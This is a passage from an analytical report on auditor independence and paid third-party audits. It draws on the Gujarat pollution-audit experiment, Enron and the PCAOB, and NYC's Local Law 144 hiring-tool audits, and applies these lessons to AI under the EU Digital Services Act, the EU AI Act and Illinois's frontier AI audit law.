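HireVue and pymetrics each chose and paid their own auditor. Nothing shows that either auditor softened a finding to please its client, but readers of the reports had no way to rule it out. In other industries, researchers have repeated auditors' work and measured how much the results differed.

### How payment shapes a finding

An auditor can favour a client to keep its business, even without a bribe. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year from auditing an AI company and expects to keep the work for four more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10 to 40 per cent, it would cost the firm $120,000 in expected fees, which is more than the firm earns from a year of auditing. If the firm also sells the company $200,000 of consulting a year, the expected cost rises to $360,000. A flat fee, paid whatever the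 result, therefore only partly protects the auditor's independence.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, collects evidence on these pressures. When car owners can choose who inspects their cars, they prefer lenient inspectors, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails them. Testing stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services passed more cars that should have failed. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditing organisations were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

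The evidence is less consistent on some points. One study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports on company takeovers. Replacing auditors regularly also has drawbacks, because a new auditor has to learn how the client works. When accountancy firms changed the partner in charge of an audit, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the next two years, but the researchers found few other benefits.

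### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays a firm to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

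Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants. They changed the rules in four ways for about half the plants, chosen by lottery.

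1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

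Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, and the auditors of those plants did not expect it. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
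| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, auditors favoured numbers that looked plausible. They reported 73 per cent of their readings for airborne particles as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the re-checks, 19 per cent of readings fell in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit.

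Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules made the difference larger, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

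The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them remained above the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

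Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell from the lottery which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. Higher fees alone probably would not have helped, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still misreport. The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They followed the scheme for only two years and warned that auditors and re-checkers might eventually start to collude.

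### What carries over to algorithms

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Audits of hiring software nearly meet these conditions, since a second auditor with the same applicants, software version and cut-off should calculate the same impact ratio. A regulator could therefore assign auditors to hiring tools, pay them from a common fund and repeat one audit in five.

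Safety tests are harder to repeat. Suppose one team reports that a model cannot help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and a second team, with better prompts and more time, gets it to help. The first team may have been less skilled rather than biased. Paying auditors to agree with a re-checker would also encourage everyone to run the same familiar tests, and would penalise a team that found something new. A re-checker could instead try to reproduce the steps the first team reported. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

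Fairness audits often have no agreed limit on how large a gap between groups can be. If the client sets the limit, assigning auditors at random won't remove the client's influence.

There are also far fewer developers of the most capable models than there were plants in the Gujarat experiment, and fewer specialists to assign to them. Forty-two firms audited the plants in the first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to understand a complicated client, although this gives the auditor and client longer to become friendly.

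### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Companies still hire and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a public body now inspects the auditors' work.

The change followed the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore audited some work it had helped to design, and would have lost both incomes if Enron had left. Raji and colleagues say Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

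In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required firms to change the lead partner on each audit periodically. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change audit firms periodically too, but Congress did not adopt this.

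Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies listed in the United States. This is weaker evidence than a lottery, because countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways. Bramwell (2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*) reports that the board's staff saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms. Cohn (2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*) reports that inspection results also improved at the six largest firms.

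Inspection results are the board's own assessments, and a firm can improve them by keeping better paperwork without catching more fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes, and that audits have a weak record of detecting fraud.

The quality of oversight also depends on who runs it. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp both the inspection programme and a new standard on firms' quality control (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has also planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Neither change would necessarily weaken inspections, but an AI oversight board would be just as exposed to new leaders with new priorities.

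### Assurance levels and rules for AI auditors

AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord under which large AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

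The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose four assurance levels also set rules for independence.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, mainly through queries, with some documents and interviews | Gaps between paperwork and practice; deliberate concealment | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest |
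| 2: moderate | Months | Several systems and some of their internal workings; samples of logs; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Accredited auditors, cooling-off periods, limits on reliance on one client |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring equipment | Somebody other than the developer pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit |
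| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus computer hardware and sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

A level-one audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-two audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

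Level three is the only level at which the proposal requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and it was not yet feasible when the paper appeared. A developer could therefore choose and pay its own auditor at the two feasible levels. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence. Their options include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry.

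Paying auditors from a regulator's fund is closest to the Gujarat scheme. An insurer has good reason to want accurate findings, since it loses money if it underestimates a risk, but it may care little about harms its policies exclude. A levy stops any one developer from withholding an auditor's fee, but an industry body that also picked the auditors might still prefer lenient ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the developer and that other team members disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and staff would wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Lawmakers in Illinois and the EU have already written some independence rules.

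### What accreditation can establish

Accreditation means an official body has assessed an organisation's competence to do audits, while certification usually recognises an individual's skills. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) examined both for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about who should accredit or certify them. Groves and colleagues concluded that neither credential is a "silver bullet". They recommend certifying people in separate specialisms, since an expert on lending software may know little about social media.

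The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify an organisation's system for managing AI. A buyer can use the standard to judge whether a certifier is qualified to examine a company's policies and procedures. A certificate for that system does not establish that a particular model is safe or fair.

Credentials also do little to reduce an auditor's incentive to please a client. The firms in Gujarat were certified and their staff had relevant degrees, but they still reported false numbers for plants that paid them. Raji and colleagues found that every scheme they surveyed in which the auditee chooses and pays a third-party auditor included accreditation, so accreditation usually coexists with this conflict of interest rather than removing it.

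### The shortage of auditors

The main practical objection to strict independence rules is that they could leave nobody to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety testing of the most capable models. Many other experts hold shares in the companies that make them. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and eleven to keep each below 10. Few firms that audit only frontier developers could find that many clients.

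Brundage and colleagues would make limited exceptions. A recent employee of a developer could advise on one technical question if somebody without ties to the company led the audit and the report disclosed the arrangement. An audit firm could reduce its dependence on frontier developers by working for other companies. Universities could supply more auditors if researchers received extra training. These are sensible compromises, but a lead auditor could sign a report that a conflicted specialist largely wrote, so the report should state who did what.

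The researchers in Gujarat improved the audits without finding a new group of auditors, and more audit firms volunteered for the scheme than it could use. A regulator could likewise pay existing AI specialists and assign them to audits. If only one team can test for a particular danger, assigning auditors at random is pointless, but the regulator can still hire that team itself and send its report to somebody other than the developer.

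### A checklist for any named auditor

In most AI audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so rejecting every such auditor would leave a reader with few audits to rely on. The questions below help the reader judge whether anything offsets this conflict of interest. If neither the auditor nor the client will answer a question, the reader should assume the less favourable answer.

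| Question | Where to look | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor, and who can replace it? | The contract, or the law that requires the audit | The company can change auditors after a bad report |
| Who pays, and on what terms? | The contract or a statement of conflicts | The fee is secret or depends on the result |
| How much of the auditor's income comes from this client? | The auditor's accounts, or a direct question | More than 10 to 15 per cent |
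| What else does the auditor sell to the client? | Both companies' websites and announcements | It helped to design what it audited |
| How close are the people involved? | Earlier reports and staff biographies | The lead auditor recently worked for the client or owns its shares |
| Is the auditor qualified for this question? | The accreditation body's register; earlier work | It has a credential for checking procedures but vouches for a model's safety |
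| Who set the pass mark, and when? | The audit plan | The client set it, or somebody changed it after seeing results |
| Has anyone repeated the work? | The published methods; an oversight body's reports | Nobody else has had the same access |
| Has the auditor ever reported a failure? | Its published audits | Every client passed |
| Who could punish a false report? | The relevant law and the accreditation rules | Nobody could fine the auditor, sue it or withdraw its accreditation |

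## Audits required by law: hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, but leaves it to the companies involved to choose the auditor, supply the data and publish the result. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It was the first law to require such audits, and they are the best-studied mandatory audits of algorithms.

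### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. A tool fits this definition if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and if that output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's final rule, a tool meets the second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

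The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a job is in the city if the employee works at least part time from a New York office, or works remotely but is attached to one. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice, but not searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet.

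The audit must be no more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, must not work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and must not have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so this is a contracted audit. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law does not require ratios for age or disability. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, the number of people whose group is unknown, and each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio.

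Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that they will use a tool and of the characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. A general statement on the careers page is enough. Ten business days after posting it, the employer may use the tool for any job, including those it advertises later, so applicants for a new job could be scored on the day it is advertised.

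A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Every day of use is a separate violation, so *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit gives a ratio of 0.30 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although the employer might be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

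### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose Employer A's tool selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70.

That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but the rule doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may be investigated but may be able to justify its method, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still face a claim.

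The rule also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If Employer A had selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. With 200 men and 200 women and the same selection rates, the gap would rarely be due to chance. One of the city's own worked examples has the same weakness. In it, a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave them a ratio of 0.789, just below four fifths. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

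To prevent misleading ratios, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if they explain why and still give the group's size and selection rate. But this exception mostly hides the smallest groups. In the early audits that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios were missing under this exception, mainly those for Indigenous people.

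Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

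### How pooled data can hide one employer's results

Employer B uses the same tool as Employer A but receives more applications and selects a smaller share of them. The vendor hires an auditor, who combines the two employers' data.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 (women) |
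| Employer B | 80 of 400 | 92 of 400 | 20% | 23% | 0.87 (men) |
| Pooled | 180 of 600 | 162 of 600 | 30% | 27% | 0.90 (women) |

The pooled ratio is better than either employer's ratio. Women do worse than men at Employer A and slightly better at Employer B, so pooling the data partly cancels out the two gaps. A woman whom Employer A rejected could read an accurate audit showing a ratio of 0.90 and never learn that Employer A's ratio was 0.70.

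Pooling can also make a fair employer look unfair. Suppose one employer selects half of its 300 male applicants and half of its 100 female applicants, while another selects a tenth of its 100 male applicants and a tenth of its 300 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled ratio is 0.50 because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

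The city allows an employer to rely on pooled data if it has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for how much of the data must be the employer's own, and the other employers may have been filling quite different jobs. Employer A could therefore hand over its records, publish the ratio of 0.90 and comply with the law.

If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set a standard for test data, though the summary must include the source of the data.

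### Why a missing audit tells outsiders so little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the searches had missed.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
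|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers already known to have published audits, which may have raised the count. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

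The 95 per cent of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have had an audit and withheld it. It might have emailed its notice to applicants, or put the documents where nobody could find them. The share of covered employers in the sample that had published an audit could therefore be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all 373 employers without a published audit used a covered tool, to 100 per cent, if none of them did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

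The uncertainty comes mainly from the phrase "substantially assist". Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the tool's score, 30 per cent on experience and 30 per cent on a manager's opinion, so the law applies. The second gives each a third, so the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion, and the employer needs no audit unless it lets the score overrule the manager. Outsiders can't see these weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's view of them. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, likewise says that employers can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

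Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may have been true for some or all of them.

An employer with bad results also has a reason not to publish them, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a regulator sue. Wright and colleagues argue that such a case could cost far more than the city's fines. But in the example they cite, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants, which is less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year. The incentive to hide an audit therefore depends on employers believing that the city is unlikely to fine them.

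Some evidence suggests that employers hide audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took its audit down before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In the audits that remained public, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level.

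### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier count less than it seems to, because a full audit contains about 23 ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. The later collection was also larger.

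Missing information makes even the favourable results hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

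About three quarters of the reports used real hiring data and 16 per cent used test data. In at least one audit, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the results couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people.

Pooling data from several employers made it hard to tell whose applicants an audit described. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain some results from the same analyses. That may be legal, but a reader of JetBlue's report could not tell how the tool had treated JetBlue's own applicants.

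### How auditors work under the law

Auditors have described many of these problems. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Interviewees volunteered, and some firms with published audits declined, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

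Auditors commonly had difficulty getting data. The law places duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data, and some vendors refused to release it or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

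This freedom makes it easy to cheat. One interviewee explained that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The department allows an audit to cover only a certain region or period if the summary explains the choice. It forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred them from names anyway. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

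Auditors also disagreed about what independence requires. Many audited companies they already knew, and some sold advice along with the audit, which American law restricts for financial auditors. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, which appears to break the rule against auditors who work for the employer.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection and could gain business from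 stricter enforcement.

The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to find out why. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The state auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the state auditors found 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison shows that the department missed faults in documents it could read, but it doesn't show how many other companies should have published an audit.

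The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than the promises, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them.

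The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, but that the department rarely tried. Wright and colleagues had described the department as having no such power.

In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still listed the Comptroller's findings among the developments employers should know about. It also listed an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires notice. New York state legislators have proposed bills that would let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers.

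### Who can call whom to account

| Who can ask | Who has to answer | What about | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | The employer | Whether it had an audit, published it and gave notice | A fine, or a court order sought by the city's lawyers |
| The city's Commission on Human Rights | The employer | Whether it discriminated | Penalties under the city's human rights law |
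| An applicant | The employer | What kind of data the tool uses, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it | A complaint to the city |
| The employer | The vendor and the auditor | Whatever their contracts cover | Loss of business |

The vendor built the tool and usually knows the most about it, but has no duties under Local Law 144. City officials had little choice about this, since most vendors are based outside the city. The auditor has no duty to applicants, and one interviewee in *Auditing Work* doubted that an auditor could serve the needs of both applicants and a company at the same time.

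The department is a forum in Bovens's sense, but a narrow one. It can ask whether an audit exists and punish an employer that has none, but it can't demand a better ratio. The Commission on Human Rights can deal with discrimination, but it depends on somebody noticing it. An applicant to Employer A who saw only the pooled ratio of 0.90 would have little reason to go to the commission.

The law was supposed to give applicants enough information to avoid unfair tools. The students had training and knew what they were looking for, but they still described the search as difficult and frustrating. Even with a clear audit, an applicant would not know whether the alternative, usually a human recruiter, is any fairer.

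### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point out that almost none of this evidence would exist without it. HireVue made people sign a legal agreement before reading its 2020 audit, whereas anyone can now download dozens of audits of hiring tools and compare them. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and the repeated results only because employers had to publish something. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but improves the ones that follow. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both *Null Compliance* and *Auditing Work*, made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal, saying, "We now know more of the failure points".

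The law also created a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Some auditors said their audits had led clients to document their software and discuss its risks for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, but that helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are less biased.

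These are real benefits, but they go mainly to researchers, auditors and later legislators. Nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination, and the gaps in the public record make it almost impossible to find out.

Several of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose making employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, so that officials would know which audits were missing. Neither change would help a woman rejected by Employer A unless the city also required each employer with enough data to publish its own impact ratio beside the pooled one.

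## Audits required of large platforms and frontier AI developers

New York City's audits measure only the selection rates of hiring tools. Under newer laws on social media platforms and the most powerful AI models, auditors assess a broader question, whether the company properly manages serious risks to the public. The company still hires the auditor, so these are contracted audits. The laws differ mainly in the standard the auditor applies and in who can act on the report.

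### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the longest record. It puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The assessment must cover the algorithms that decide what each user sees.

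Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act and kept any promises it made under the EU's codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence the work.

The independence rules are more detailed than New York City's. An audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee can't depend on the result. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, much longer than the three-year limit that failed to keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

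An auditor can give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 30 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 20, so a reader has to check the conclusions on each duty to tell them apart.

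If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend changes and say how soon the platform should make them. The platform has a month to respond in writing. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from what it publishes, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full version.

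Platforms published the first audit reports in November 2024. Some auditors gave negative opinions, so paying an auditor doesn't guarantee a positive opinion. But some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among those outsiders most wanted to know about.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. The audits have not yet led to such fines. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, followed an investigation the Commission had opened two years earlier, before the first audits appeared.

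The auditor's hardest task is deciding what counts as a "reasonable" or "effective" measure. The platform must tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who has no better benchmarks may adopt the platform's, which in effect lets the platform set the standard for its own audit, but the law gives the auditor grounds to reject a benchmark as too weak.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

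The EU relies much less on outside auditors for systems its AI Act calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. For most of these, the provider audits its own system against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies, though regulators can later ask for the supporting documents.

Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, particularly where the provider hasn't fully followed official technical standards. If a product already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, that process also covers its AI. The provider normally pays the assessor.

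An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill had support from both parties, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification.

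The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It covers the same developers as California's SB 53, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

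The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so shares would clearly count, but it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would. Unlike the EU, Illinois sets no waiting period between consulting and auditing and no limit on how long one firm can audit the same developer. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report, which lets readers see the conflicts but doesn't remove them.

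#### Compliance or safety

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model, and avoid misleading statements. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer chooses its approach to each.

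Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test each model on questions about biological weapons and add safeguards if the model answers more than 80 per cent correctly. A new model answers 74 per cent correctly, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The developer ran the test and applied its own rule, so the auditor could correctly report that it had followed its framework, even though a biologist might consider a model dangerous at 40 per cent.

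Two provisions could widen the audit. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements. If the developer had announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, the auditor would have reason to ask whether the 74 per cent score contradicted that. The developer could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which the Act allows. So Illinois auditors will mostly judge compliance, and will consider safety mainly through what the developer has promised or claimed.

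There is a case for auditing compliance first, because two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company ran the tests it promised, while nobody has an agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Companies also break promises, and an annual check makes that harder to hide. But a developer can reduce its chance of failing the audit by promising less.

#### Access and publication

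The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These rules protect valuable secrets, but an auditor who leaves without notes can't easily show others how she reached her conclusion.

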